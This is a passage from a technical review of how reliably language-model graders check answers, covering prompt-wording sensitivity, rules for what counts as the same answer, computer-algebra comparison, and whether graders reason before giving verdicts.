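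All four losses still differ from zero after clustering. This is a weak result, because the formula above gives a loss whenever two wordings produce different probabilities. The team also tested whether each loss exceeds 0.02, which it took as the smallest difference that matters in practice. Coherence and factuality pass this test. Preference narrowly fails, because its p-value rises from 0.042 to about 0.083 after correction for testing four tasks. Relevance clearly fails. All four would have passed if the team had treated the judges as independent. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because the team chose it after seeing the first judge's results. At a threshold of 0.05, only coherence would pass.

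Much of the coherence loss comes from the five-point scale, since the loss drops to 0.074 when the ratings are merged into two levels. Most disagreeing ratings on that task differed by one point, as one would expect if wording matters mainly in borderline cases.

None of the four tasks supplies a reference answer. Factuality is the closest to answer checking because the judge has to say whether something is correct. On that task, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict on every repeat but changed 11 of its 250 verdicts when the prompt's wording changed. The losses ranged from 0.012 for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 0.140 for Mistral's Magistral Small. Larger models were not reliably steadier. Three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters lost 0.060, 0.042 and 0.044, respectively.

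The same loss of agreement can move a benchmark score by different amounts, depending on which way the verdicts change. If all 11 of Haiku's changes had gone from "yes" to "no", the share of statements it accepted would have fallen by 4.4 percentage points. With six changes in one direction and five in the other, the share would have moved by only 0.4 points.

Some of the measured loss may not come from wording. The team checked by program that paired instructions ask for the same labels and never reverse the question, but no independent reader confirmed that they mean the same thing. The scoring also counts an unreadable reply as a disagreement. On the relevance task, about 33% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies were unreadable under one set of instructions and 12% under the other, so its apparent loss of 0.158 came largely from unreadable replies. The team excluded that result from the averages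 because Sonnet's repeats agreed only 79% of the time. The judges also skew towards small and medium-sized models, and none are from OpenAI.

These figures come from a benchmark that Bellibatlu and colleagues rebuilt after reviewers found serious design faults in an earlier version, which was withdrawn. The team had written the items into its own software but described them as taken from existing benchmarks. In the tasks with two candidates, the correct one always came first, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect. One factuality instruction asked whether a response contained errors, which reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", so a judge that answered both versions correctly appeared to change its verdict. Every judge seemed to flip at nearly the same rate, which pointed to a fault in the test. The earlier version also used only three judges, all from one developer, and its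 conclusion that the task matters more than the choice of judge did not hold with 25 judges.

### Typos, line breaks and synonyms

Even small edits that don't change a prompt's instructions can affect the verdict. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) made three altered copies of each grading prompt: one with typos in five important words, one with three extra line breaks, and one with synonyms for five verbs or adjectives. Seven models, run at temperature zero, then rated summaries, dialogues, chatbot responses and images.

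To compare the copies, the team borrowed a statistical model from educational testing. It assumes that each rated item has a hidden quality θ, which stays the same whatever the prompt, and that each copy of the prompt turns quality into scores in its own way:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here βₖ is the quality at which an item has an even chance of scoring k or more, and α is how sharply the scores separate good items from bad ones. For the original prompt and each of the three copies, the team calculated how much quality varies among items with the same score. It then divided the standard deviation of these four figures by their mean. A ratio of zero means the edits made no difference by this measure, and the team accepts ratios up to 0.10.

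No model was acceptable on every criterion. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 0.05 on three qualities of summaries but 0.29 on the fourth, coherence. The smaller GPT-4o-mini ranged from 0.04 to 0.92 on the same four. Image ratings were much less stable, with ratios between 0.16 and 1.32.

More detailed instructions tended to make ratings more consistent. When GPT-4o rated the naturalness of dialogue, its ratio fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with a fuller description of the criterion, probably because the rating then depended less on any single word. The ratio fell to 0.01 when the model also had to reason step by step. But adding the step-by-step request made GPT-4o-mini less consistent on all five dialogue criteria than the detailed description alone.

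Choi and colleagues did not rerun any prompt unchanged, so part of the variation may be ordinary run-to-run noise. The standard deviation is also uncertain because it comes from only four versions. Their ratio shows that trivial edits can affect quality ratings, but it cannot be converted into a share of changed verdicts and gives no estimate for answer checking.

A more elaborate remedy is to settle the interpretation of the criteria once, before grading starts. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) have a language model turn a rubric into a fixed checklist, which the judge then applies to every text, citing evidence for its decisions. They report that scores for essays, summaries and similar texts changed less than with other methods when the rubric was reworded without changing its meaning. Fixing the checklist guarantees only that the judge uses the same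 one for every text, because a model given a reworded rubric can still write a different checklist.

### Two prompts for checking the same answers

The most direct evidence on checking against a reference answer comes from the CompassVerifier paper. Liu and colleagues tested general-purpose models and their own trained checkers, the CompassVerifier models, on the harder part of VerifyBench, a 2025 answer-checking benchmark by Yan and colleagues. They ran each general-purpose model twice, once with a prompt they had written and once with the prompt supplied with the benchmark.

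| Checker | Accuracy, team's prompt | Accuracy, benchmark's prompt | F1, team's prompt | F1, benchmark's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4% | 60.9% | 0.398 | 0.450 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 78.8% | about 72% | 0.589 | 0.558 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.5% | about 63% | 0.617 | 0.500 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.8% | 78.6% | 0.622 | 0.609 |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 87.4% | about 86% | 0.774 | 0.750 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 88.1% | about 86% | 0.790 | 0.733 |
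| CompassVerifier-32B | 89.7% | 86.8% | 0.811 | 0.743 |

Switching from the team's prompt to the benchmark's lowered DeepSeek-V3's score by 3.2 percentage points and Qwen2.5-72B's by about 15. The 72B model was almost level with the 32B model with the team's prompt but about 9 points behind it with the benchmark's. Comparing graders with a single prompt can therefore be misleading.

Switching from the team's prompt to the benchmark's made Qwen2.5-72B more lenient, adding about 16 false accepts per 100 responses and removing about one false reject. These changes can be calculated from accuracy and F1. If e is the share of verdicts that are wrong, a grader correctly accepts a share e × F1 / (2 × (1 − F1)) of all responses, and correct rejections make up the rest of its accuracy. With the benchmark's prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's correct accepts rose from 17% to 18% of all responses, while its correct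 rejections fell from 61% to about 45%. The other three general models also became more lenient. DeepSeek-V3, for example, made about five more false accepts per 100 responses and two fewer false rejects. CompassVerifier-32B became stricter, with about three more false rejects per 100 responses.

The study compared two complete prompts, which may have differed in their criteria and reply format as well as their wording. Some of the loss may therefore reflect a different grading standard, and the figures do not estimate wording sensitivity as defined above. The team did not repeat either prompt unchanged, but the models ran at temperature zero, where repeat runs usually differ on only a few percent of items and many of those changes cancel out. Noise could explain some of DeepSeek-V3's 3.2 points, but it is very unlikely to explain a loss of 15.

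The trained checkers from other developers did worse. With the prompts used in their training, three xVerify models scored between 77.9% and 83.2%, and a 7-billion-parameter checker from Tencent scored 82.4%. Liu and colleagues report that all four completely failed to follow the instructions in the benchmark's prompt, so they have no score with that prompt. A checker trained on only one prompt format may have learned to respond to little else.

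CompassVerifier's training data included many rewritten versions of the grading prompt, which probably explains why it handled an unfamiliar one. That explanation is untested, because the team never trained a version without the rewritten prompts.

Liu and colleagues had already encountered this problem while building their benchmark, VerifierBench. When DeepSeek-V3 checked disputed responses with several different prompts, its verdicts often conflicted, and no single prompt worked for every dataset. Questions in Chinese, for instance, needed a prompt in Chinese. Human annotators marked most of the remaining disputed responses as wrong, which again suggests that graders tend to accept too many answers in doubtful cases.

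### Rewording the question instead

Good evidence also supports the opposite view, that language-model graders make evaluation less sensitive to prompts. Earlier studies had found that small changes to a prompt could greatly change a model's score and even reorder a ranking. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that the scoring methods were responsible. They gave seven models the questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. They scored the answers both with traditional methods and with a grader, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the question and the reference answer.

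On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the traditional method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options and ignores what the model would write. Scored this way, Google's Gemma 2 got between 25% and 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the grader, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. The grader also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time.

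Most of the apparent sensitivity on that benchmark therefore came from the scoring method. Older models showed the same pattern, so the improvement was not simply due to newer models being more robust. For Meta's Llama 2 7B, from 2023, the standard deviation fell from 14 points to under 2. On the MATH benchmark, however, a rule-based checker that could simplify expressions gave rankings as stable as the language model grader's.

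Three human annotators also marked a sample of the answers. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with the grader's (kappa of 0.92 overall), with the weakest agreement on questions about stories (0.67). The human verdicts show that individual answers can change even when averages stay stable. The tested model was right with some templates and wrong with others on 27% of the questions.

Hua and colleagues and Bellibatlu and colleagues can both be right because they changed different prompts. Hua's team reworded the question to the model under test and kept the grader's instruction fixed, while Bellibatlu's team reworded the judge's instruction and kept the item fixed. A slightly more lenient grading instruction will raise the score under all 12 question templates by a similar amount and barely change the standard deviation across them. The difference in leniency would appear only if another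 team scored the same answers with another instruction.

The tasks differ in difficulty as well. Checking whether a response chose option B, when the reference is B, leaves few borderline cases for a rewording to affect. Hua and colleagues found that even replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the grader changed no model's average score on ARC-Challenge by more than 0.8 points. The harder part of Yan and colleagues' VerifyBench contains many more borderline cases, and a new prompt lowered one grader's score on it by 15 points. The effect of the grading prompt therefore seems to depend largely on how many answers are hard to compare with the reference, although none of these studies varied that number directly.

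### Verdicts that should have changed

Low wording sensitivity is a good sign only if verdicts do change when the meaning changes.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. They took 1,000 conversations, with responses from two models, Gemma and Llama, and had a third model rewrite a criterion for each to require the opposite. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, assessed each response against both versions. If a response meets one version and fails the other, the verdict should reverse. It reversed for only 16.8% of Gemma's responses and 32.2% of Llama's.

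In nearly all the failures, Qwen returned "violated" for both the original criterion and its opposite. This happened for 82.4% of Gemma's responses and 64.7% of Llama's. If each response satisfied exactly one of the two versions, a perfect judge would have returned "satisfied" in half of its verdicts. Qwen did so in about 9% of its verdicts on Gemma's responses and 19% on Llama's. The main problem was its strong tendency to return "violated" regardless of the criterion.

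Some of those double violations may have been correct. A response that never mentions a drug fails both a criterion that it should recommend the drug and a criterion that it should advise against the drug. The team checked by hand that the meaning was reversed in each pair, but a response can still satisfy neither version. The judge also ran at temperature 1 without exact repeats, so chance caused an unknown share of both the reversals and the failures to reverse.

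A second experiment avoids part of this difficulty by keeping the criterion fixed and changing the response. For each of 493 criteria, a model wrote one response to satisfy it and another to violate it. Qwen judged both correctly in 37.7% of the pairs and got both wrong in 17.8%. In the rest it gave both responses the same verdict, so about 60% of its individual verdicts were correct, compared with 50% for guessing. Qwen seems to have had trouble with the task itself, besides reacting poorly to the instruction. Bagaria and colleagues tested no other judge, and a stronger model might follow a reversed criterion far more reliably.

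## What counts as the same answer

Some verdicts differ because the prompt does not define what counts as correct. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a question asks for the value of a chain of functions, the reference answer is 2√2, and the response gives √8. They label the response correct because the numbers are equal and the question did not ask for a particular form. If the question were "Simplify √8", the same response would be wrong, because it only repeats the question. A grader that checks only whether two expressions are equal would wrongly accept √8 in the second case.

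Grading prompts often leave unclear what counts as the same answer. The CompassVerifier paper prints four prompts. One accepts any answer with the same meaning as the reference, and another calls for "semantic equivalence, not syntax", so an unsimplified answer to a simplification question would probably pass under both. The other two tell the grader to look for mandatory requirements, such as simplification, so the same answer should fail. But they also accept equivalent expressions, and the grader has to decide which clause takes priority.

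### Cases with two defensible verdicts

In each case below, a careful marker could defend either verdict. The last column gives a sentence that would settle the case if added to the grading prompt.

| Case | Reason to accept | Reason to reject | Sentence for the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent but unsimplified formula, when the task was to simplify | It has the right value | Simplifying was the task | "If the question asks for a particular form, reject other forms." |
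| 6.66 where the reference has 6.64 | The difference is 0.3% | The last digit is wrong | "Accept numbers within 1% unless the question sets a precision." |
| 12 where the reference has 12 m/s | The unit may be obvious | A speed needs a unit | "Accept a bare number only if the question names the unit." |
| "Sodium chloride" where the reference has NaCl | It is the same compound | The question may test formulas | "Accept any name or formula for the compound unless the question asks for one kind." |
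| One of several answers in the reference | Each may be sufficient | The list may be a complete set | "One listed answer is enough unless the question asks for all." |
| Three-part question, with two parts answered only in the working | Every part has a right answer | The final answer is incomplete | "Accept parts answered anywhere in the response." |
| Right items in a different order | The items match | The order may be part of the answer | "Ignore order unless the question asks for one." |
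| Right derivation, wrong final line | The working reaches the answer | A reader would use the final line | "Judge only the last answer given." |
| Right answer, then truncated or endlessly repeated text | The answer is there | The response never finished | "Mark unfinished or looping responses invalid, even if they contain the answer." |

Each sentence is a choice, and the opposite rule would often work as well. Liu and colleagues derived their rules by asking annotators to explain their labels and sorting the explanations into 35 recurring patterns. Of these, 11 lead to "correct", 17 to "incorrect" and 7 to "invalid". Several patterns come in pairs that differ only in what the question requires. For example, giving one of several listed answers is enough unless the question asks for all of them.

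Rounding is harder to settle with one sentence. Two of the paper's prompts accept numbers that match "when rounded appropriately", while a third allows a 1% tolerance. OpenAI's FrontierScience prompt accepts numbers that agree to one decimal place. Under the 1% rule, 6.64 and 6.66 match, but they don't match to one decimal place because they round to 6.6 and 6.7. The reverse happens with 0.031 and 0.034, which differ by almost 10% but both round to 0.0. VerifierBench largely avoids this kind of dispute because Liu and colleagues left out questions with an unclear numerical tolerance, along with proofs and open-ended problems.

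Researchers agree more on grading a response by its final answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), whose *VerifyBench* is a different benchmark from the one of the same name by Yan and colleagues, mark a response wrong if it derives the right result but then states a different final answer. Liu and colleagues likewise accept a response that corrects an early mistake and reject one that abandons a right answer.

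Some of the 35 patterns still overlap. One accepts a multi-part response whose answers are scattered through the working, and another rejects a response if it gives a different number of final answers from the reference. A response that works out all three parts of a question but gives only the third answer at the end fits both patterns.

### Invalid responses

VerifierBench's "invalid" label covers both unusable responses and faulty questions or reference answers. Separating these cases from wrong answers is useful because a truncated response may only reflect a length limit, and a faulty question should not count against any model.

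The paper's definitions of the "invalid" label do not quite match. The prompt used for the main tests counts any response with a lot of abnormal repetition as invalid, but the list of patterns does so only if the repetition makes the answer unidentifiable. A response that gives the right answer and then loops is therefore invalid under the prompt but could be correct under the list. The prompt also includes an instruction, in capital letters, never to challenge the question or the reference answer, so a grader that follows it cannot use the label for a faulty question.

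General-purpose models do poorly on the "invalid" label. GPT-4.1's accuracy on VerifierBench averaged 81.1% over four subject areas when "invalid" counted as "incorrect", but fell to 74.4% with three separate labels. CompassVerifier-32B, which was trained for the task, fell only from 90.8% to 89.4%. Liu and colleagues found that general models often overlook repetition and truncation. The ban on questioning the question may also explain some of the errors, but it applied to both models, so it cannot easily explain the difference between them.

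### Why one prompt did not suit every dataset

Differences in standards are a likely reason no single prompt had worked everywhere, though Liu and colleagues did not test this. VerifierBench draws on more than a dozen datasets. A grader must require an exact order for its word-sorting puzzles, but accept different forms of a formula for its olympiad problems and paraphrases for its factual questions. A prompt strict enough for the puzzles can therefore lead the grader to reject correct formulas.

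Liu and colleagues also tried voting across prompts, but voting cannot supply a missing standard. If the prompts share a rule that does not suit the question, they will tend to produce the same wrong verdict. All three of the paper's step-by-step prompts, probably the ones used in the vote, require the grader to reject partial matches on multi-part questions. If the prompts differ, the majority verdict follows the most common standard among them, which may not be the one the question needs. The need for Chinese prompts on Chinese questions, however, looks more like a problem of comprehension than of standards.

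Another option is to choose the instructions separately for each question. *Mixture of Graders* (2026) trains a small model to pick a grading strategy based on the problem and its reference solution. On difficult competition mathematics, this reduced the mean squared error of the scores by up to 27.8% compared with the best single strategy. The graders awarded points for solutions rather than matching final answers, so the result only indirectly supports using this approach to check final answers.

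### What computer algebra can settle

Teachers who mark mathematics by computer have to choose explicitly what counts as the same answer. STACK, a marking system built on the algebra program Maxima, offers seven ways to compare two expressions. Its *Equivalence answer tests* lists them roughly from strictest to loosest. The most widely used test subtracts one expression from the other, simplifies the result and checks whether it is zero.

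Suppose the task is to expand (x + 1)² and the reference answer is x² + 2x + 1. Three of the tests give these results:

| Response | Identical structure | Equal apart from order and grouping | Algebraically equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + 2x + 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2x + x² + 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| x² + x + x + 1 | No | No | Yes |
| (x + 1)² | No | No | Yes |

The equivalence test accepts (x + 1)², so a student who copied the question would pass. The middle test rejects it but also rejects x² + x + x + 1, which is expanded, although its like terms haven't been combined. A teacher has to decide whether that matters. STACK's *Answer tests* therefore lists separate tests for the form of an expression, its numerical accuracy and its units.

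A program can check a list of solutions by substituting each one into the equation. But according to STACK, an empty list passes this check because it contains no wrong solutions, so the teacher must also check that no correct solutions are missing.

When the standard is equivalence, algebra is enough to settle most routine cases. But Maxima cannot establish Cardano's identity ∛(√108 + 10) − ∛(√108 − 10) = 2, and it can fail to match 452 with 4.52 × 10² because the computer stores 4.52 inexactly. STACK recommends numerical tests for such cases. It also treats the sets {−√2/√3} and {−2/√6} as different, although the two numbers are equal. An extra simplification step would fix this, but applying it everywhere would make the program expand expressions such as (x − a)⁶⁰⁰⁰, which is far too slow.

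In language-model evaluation, the obstacle is often notation rather than algebra. Yosef, Anschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation*, present failures of symbolic comparison in two popular evaluation frameworks, Lighteval and SimpleRL, and propose a language-model grader instead. One failure involves two ways of writing the current in a discharging circuit, I(0)e^(−t/RC) and I(t) = I₀e^(−t/RC). Matching them takes no algebra, but the program has to recognize that "I(t) =" only names the quantity and that I(0) and I₀ are the same current. Huang and colleagues show a similar failure, in which a checker rejected n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 when the reference answer was C with indices n and 4, the standard notation for the number of ways to choose four things from n. Their recall figures for rule-based checkers are a better guide to how often such failures happen than these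 selected examples.

Sometimes two answers differ in notation and it is also unclear how strict the grader should be. In a physics example from Li and colleagues, the reference gives a particle's path as y = (2/3)x − 20/3 and the response gives x = (3/2)y + 10. Both equations describe the same line. A program that compares whole equations will accept the response, but one that compares only the right-hand sides will reject it. A strict grader could also reject it if the question asked for y as a function of x.

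### How closely people agree

Written rules help human markers but don't remove all disagreement. Li and colleagues' benchmark has 3,989 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, each with one response from the reasoning model QwQ-32B, averaging about 4,500 tokens. Two annotators labelled each response and a third person reviewed the labels. Under the rules, annotators could accept NaCl for sodium chloride, common or systematic chemical names, and technical, everyday or Latin terms in biology. They took unclear cases to the team responsible for the standards, which discussed them and added examples to the guidelines.

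Li and colleagues report agreement between annotators of between 0.88 and 0.92 but do not name the statistic. If it is the share of matching labels, annotators disagreed on 8% to 12% of responses. If it is Cohen's kappa, they disagreed on only about 4% to 6%, given that 45% of the responses were correct. Either way, a grader that differs from one annotator on 5% of responses may be doing about as well as a second annotator would.

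Agreement between two annotators is only a rough ceiling for a grader. The final labels went through review and discussion, so they should be more reliable than one person's judgment, and a good grader could match them more often than two annotators match each other. In Huang and colleagues' check on 1,000 shorter comparisons, GPT-4o's kappa against human annotators was 0.93. Annotators in Li and colleagues' project could ask for a ruling when the guidelines were unclear, but a grader normally has only its prompt.

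### Plain mistakes

Many wrong verdicts occur even when the standard is clear. One VerifierBench item requires 17 words in alphabetical order, and the response puts "octennial" before "ocean". That is wrong under any reasonable standard, so a grader that accepts the response has missed the error.

*Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (2026) gives stronger evidence from Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad problems. When Omni-Judge, the benchmark's trained checker, disagreed with another judge, experts found Omni-Judge wrong 96.4% of the time. If both verdicts had usually been defensible, the experts should have been more evenly divided. Omni-Judge could also have produced this pattern by consistently applying a standard the experts rejected, but the study attributes it to Omni-Judge's limited ability.

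Errors also depend heavily on the type of answer. These are F1 scores on VerifierBench:

| Checker | Multiple choice | Number | Formula | Multi-part | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.650 | 0.113 | 0.184 | 0.402 | 0.239 |
| GPT-4o | 0.819 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.370 | 0.354 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.910 | 0.316 | 0.229 | 0.447 | 0.433 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.826 | 0.489 | 0.435 | 0.526 | 0.504 |
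| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.876 | 0.489 | 0.393 | 0.520 | 0.541 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 0.970 | 0.747 | 0.714 | 0.892 | 0.746 |

Sequences are hard to grade because the grader must compare every element. Among models about the size of the 7-billion-parameter checker built by Liu and colleagues, no baseline exceeded 0.40 on sequences. Liu and colleagues state this limit for all baselines, but larger models did better. No general-purpose model exceeded 0.541.

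Accuracy on sequences was much higher, at 88.3% for GPT-4.1 and 85.5% for DeepSeek-V3, but only about 10% to 15% of the sequence responses were correct, judging from the published accuracies and F1 scores. A grader that rejected every sequence would therefore have been 85% to 90% accurate, with an F1 of zero.

The same problem is clearer with formulas. By the same calculation, between 27% and 35% of the formula responses were correct, but GPT-4o correctly accepted only about 2% of all formula responses, so it must have rejected more than nine in ten of the correct ones. In doubtful cases, graders more often have the opposite fault of accepting too much. The rate of wrong rejections would probably be much lower in ordinary use, because the benchmark keeps only responses that had divided other checkers, and the graders had to give a verdict without written reasoning.

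A training experiment gives a rough idea of how much clearer standards might help. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter checker with and without about 24,000 synthetic examples built from their error patterns. The examples raised accuracy from 84.0% to 86.4%, which removed about 15% of the errors. Adding examples of equivalent formulas instead raised it to 86.7%, and adding both sets raised it to 87.5%. The error patterns include plain mistakes as well as disputed standards, and the basic training data already contained thousands of verdicts, so the 15% doesn't measure the share of errors caused by unstated standards.

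## What the grader is shown and how it must reply

Two graders applying the same standard to the same response can disagree if only one sees the working behind the final answer, or if one must reply in a single word while the other may reason first. The people who set up the evaluation make these choices, often to save time or money. A poor choice can change the verdict, or produce a reply that the software cannot read, so that no verdict is recorded.

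### Extracted answer or full response

Extracting the final answer first means the grader doesn't have to process thousands of tokens of working. It also can't mistake an intermediate result for the answer, or give credit for good working that ends in a wrong answer. But extraction can remove information the grader needs. For example, a response might define t as a time in minutes and end with "t = 90", when the reference answer is 1.5 hours. The full response is right, but the extracted 90 looks wrong.

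Showing the grader a full response also causes problems when the response mentions several answers. In an example from *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, a model names the right type of software weakness while reasoning, then contradicts itself and never settles on an answer. The grader's instructions prohibited assembling an answer from such passing mentions, and the grader correctly recorded that the response had no final answer.

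Li and colleagues tested both kinds of input on their VerifyBench, which has 3,989 mathematics and science questions at university or competition level. They used QwQ-32B to write the responses and told it to put each final answer in a marked box. The checker received the question, the reference answer, and either the contents of the box or the whole response. For each kind of input, the team limited the checker's reply to 8 tokens in one test and 4,000 in another. They tested nine general-purpose models and six trained checkers, all with the prompt from the xVerify paper and a temperature of 0.2.

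With the 8-token limit, the trained checker xVerify-9B-C correctly judged 89.07% of the extracted answers and 90.96% of the full responses. Its physics score was 2 points higher with the full response, while its chemistry score hardly changed. Li and colleagues report that the general-purpose models depended more on which input they received, and often resorted to literal matching when given only the extracted answer. The boxed answers were also easy to extract, so a program would probably miss more answers in responses without boxes.

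### Verdict at once or reasoning first

The reply limit had a much larger effect than the kind of input. These are overall accuracies on the full responses:

| Checker | Type | 8 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 83.52% | 82.35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | General | 84.10% | 84.75% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General | 85.34% | about 85% |
| Qwen3-8B | General | No verdict | 84.38% |
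| Qwen3-14B | General | No verdict | 91.11% |
| Qwen3-32B | General | No verdict | 84.69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled 7B | General | No verdict | 77.07% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled 14B | General | No verdict | 83.02% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled 32B | General | No verdict | 81.85% |
| xVerify-9B-C | Trained | 90.96% | 90.86% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Trained | No verdict | 81.91% |

A limit of eight tokens leaves enough room to write "correct" or "incorrect". But the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-distilled models and two trained checkers write out their reasoning first, so they reached the limit before giving any valid verdict. A total failure like this is easy to notice, but a limit of, say, 2,000 tokens could mislead more because it would cut off only the longest reasoning, which probably concerns the hardest answers.

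With 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-14B matched the best trained checker. But the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models scored more than 6 points lower, and all three distilled models did even worse, so letting a model reason does not guarantee accurate grading. The Qwen2.5 models state a verdict immediately under both limits, so their scores barely changed. The table therefore doesn't show how reasoning changes the accuracy of any single model.

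The paper gives Qwen2.5-32B an overall accuracy of 81.20% with the longer limit, but the model's four subject scores imply about 85%. The recall figures of two xVerify models appear to have switched places between the tables for the two limits, so individual recall figures are unreliable. The percentages also suggest that there were only about 250 biology responses, compared with roughly 1,000 in each other subject, so biology has little weight in the overall scores. They imply that about 88% of the physics responses were correct, so a grader that accepted every one would have scored slightly higher than Qwen2.5-7B's 86.66%.

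The xVerify paper (Chen et al.) made a more direct comparison by running GPT-4o as a grader with and without reasoning before its verdict. It used two test sets of more than 6,000 responses each, one resembling xVerify's training data and the other from unfamiliar benchmarks.

| | Verdict at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, test set | 96.39% | 96.95% |
| Accuracy, unfamiliar data | 96.18% | 95.92% |
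| Cost, test set | $13.09 | $20.15 |

With reasoning, GPT-4o made about 15% fewer errors on the test set and about 7% more on the unfamiliar data, and it cost 54% more to run. On the mathematics questions, where one might expect reasoning to help most, accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points on both sets. GPT-4o produced the first two rounds of labels for these data, which could inflate all of these scores, although human annotators then reviewed every item.

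Most of these answers were probably easy to compare with the reference, so GPT-4o had little to gain from reasoning. Reasoning should matter more when the comparison takes several steps, as in the three-mass problem, because the model can write down intermediate results and use them. But each extra step is also another chance to make a mistake or raise an irrelevant objection.

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) compared quick and reasoned verdicts from 13 small models of up to 14 billion parameters. Each grader had the reference answer, along with a worked solution where the dataset supplied one. Each judged 64,824 responses to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning, once in at most 10 tokens and once in at most 8,192. Three more models always reason, so they could not produce a verdict within 10 tokens.

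On mathematics, the quick verdicts were more accurate for 8 of the 13 models, typically by 2 to 7 points on the datasets where they helped. On general reasoning, the reasoned verdicts were more accurate for 8 of the 13. Over all the questions, reasoning lowered the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4 from 89.55% to 87.17% and raised that of Qwen2.5-7B from 77.45% to 86.62%. The largest difference among the stronger models was on WinoGrande, a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to, where reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.43% to 94.55%.

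Laddha and colleagues suggest that common-sense questions are hard to settle in ten tokens. That would explain why a model struggles to answer them, but these graders were given the answer and only had to check whether the response chose the same option. Many of the errors may have had another cause, such as trouble finding the chosen option in the response. Only the quick setting's prompt told the grader to focus on the final answer, which may account for part of the advantage on mathematics. A rule-based program supplied the labels treated as correct, so some apparent grading errors may be mistakes in those labels.

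Recent results with reasoning models are more favourable, but they mostly come from judges that choose between two responses without a reference answer. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that models were more accurate with reasoning mode on, and that giving non-reasoning models examples, rubrics or reference answers did not close the gap. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning scored 84.0% on JudgeBench, about the same as OpenAI's far stronger GPT-5.6 without reasoning. A judge on JudgeBench has to work out which response is correct, which a grader with a reference answer often doesn't need to do. That probably explains much of the difference from the GPT-4o result.

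The same experiment shows a way to avoid losing verdicts at the token limit. If Qwen3.5-4B had not reached a verdict after 4,000 tokens, the software ended its reasoning and required an answer. This happened for 63% of the verdicts on JudgeBench, and every call produced a valid verdict. Accuracy remained high, although forced verdicts may be less accurate than they would have been with more tokens. With reasoning, the median judgment took 117 seconds on a laptop's graphics chip, compared with 0.7 seconds for a model of the same size that answers without reasoning.

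*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) examined individual cases and also found that the effect of reasoning depends on the task. Reasoning helped judges with mathematics and code, where they had to check intermediate steps, but made little difference on short factual questions. In some cases it made judgments worse by introducing irrelevant considerations. These are selected examples, so they suggest reasons for the mixed results but do not show how common each case is.

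A grader can also give its verdict first and explain it afterwards. The explanation then cannot affect the verdict, because the model has already written it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared the two orders with Qwen2.5-3B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as judges. The judges checked medical and scientific answers against rubric criteria, without a reference answer, in eight combinations of judge, subject and answering model. Accuracy was measured as agreement with the majority of three larger models, and giving the verdict first produced the highest accuracy in five of the eight combinations. The team suggests that a weak judge that explains first may write an inaccurate critique and then follow it. Giving the verdict first also made the judges mark more criteria as met, both rightly and wrongly.

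Reasoning does not consistently affect stability either. In the same study, judges that gave only a verdict were the most consistent across repeat runs. Feng and colleagues found that on hard comparisons, removing the explanation made weaker models much less consistent but left strong ones such as DeepSeek-V3 stable or slightly better.

Reasoning can also make a grader more responsive to its instructions. Laddha and colleagues gave five models six different roles, including a strict grader and a lenient one. Phi-4-mini's accuracy differed between its best and worst roles by 1 point when it gave quick verdicts and by 12 points when it reasoned. In the strict role, its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 75.7% when it reasoned, apparently because the reasoning led it to reject correct answers. Reasoning widened the gap between the best and worst roles for three of the five models and narrowed it for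 the other two.

### Free text or an enforced schema

A program has to find the verdict in the grader's reply. The prompt can request a format, such as JSON, which stores text in named fields, or the software can enforce one. *ClaimDB* (2026), a fact-checking benchmark, describes how enforcement works. The software converts the required format, called a schema, into a grammar. At each step, the software blocks every token the grammar does not allow, and the model chooses from the rest, so the reply always has the right form.

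A schema that blocks tokens can change the verdict. Suppose a grader would begin its reply with "The" with probability 0.6, "CORRECT" with 0.25 and "INCORRECT" with 0.15. If the schema allows only the two labels, their probabilities become 0.625 and 0.375, and greedy decoding immediately returns "CORRECT". Without the schema, the grader would have started an explanation, which might have led it to "INCORRECT". A schema can preserve the reasoning by putting an explanation field before the verdict field. After a pilot with a very small reasoning allowance produced about 24% parse failures, Ayyagari adopted a schema and kept that order.

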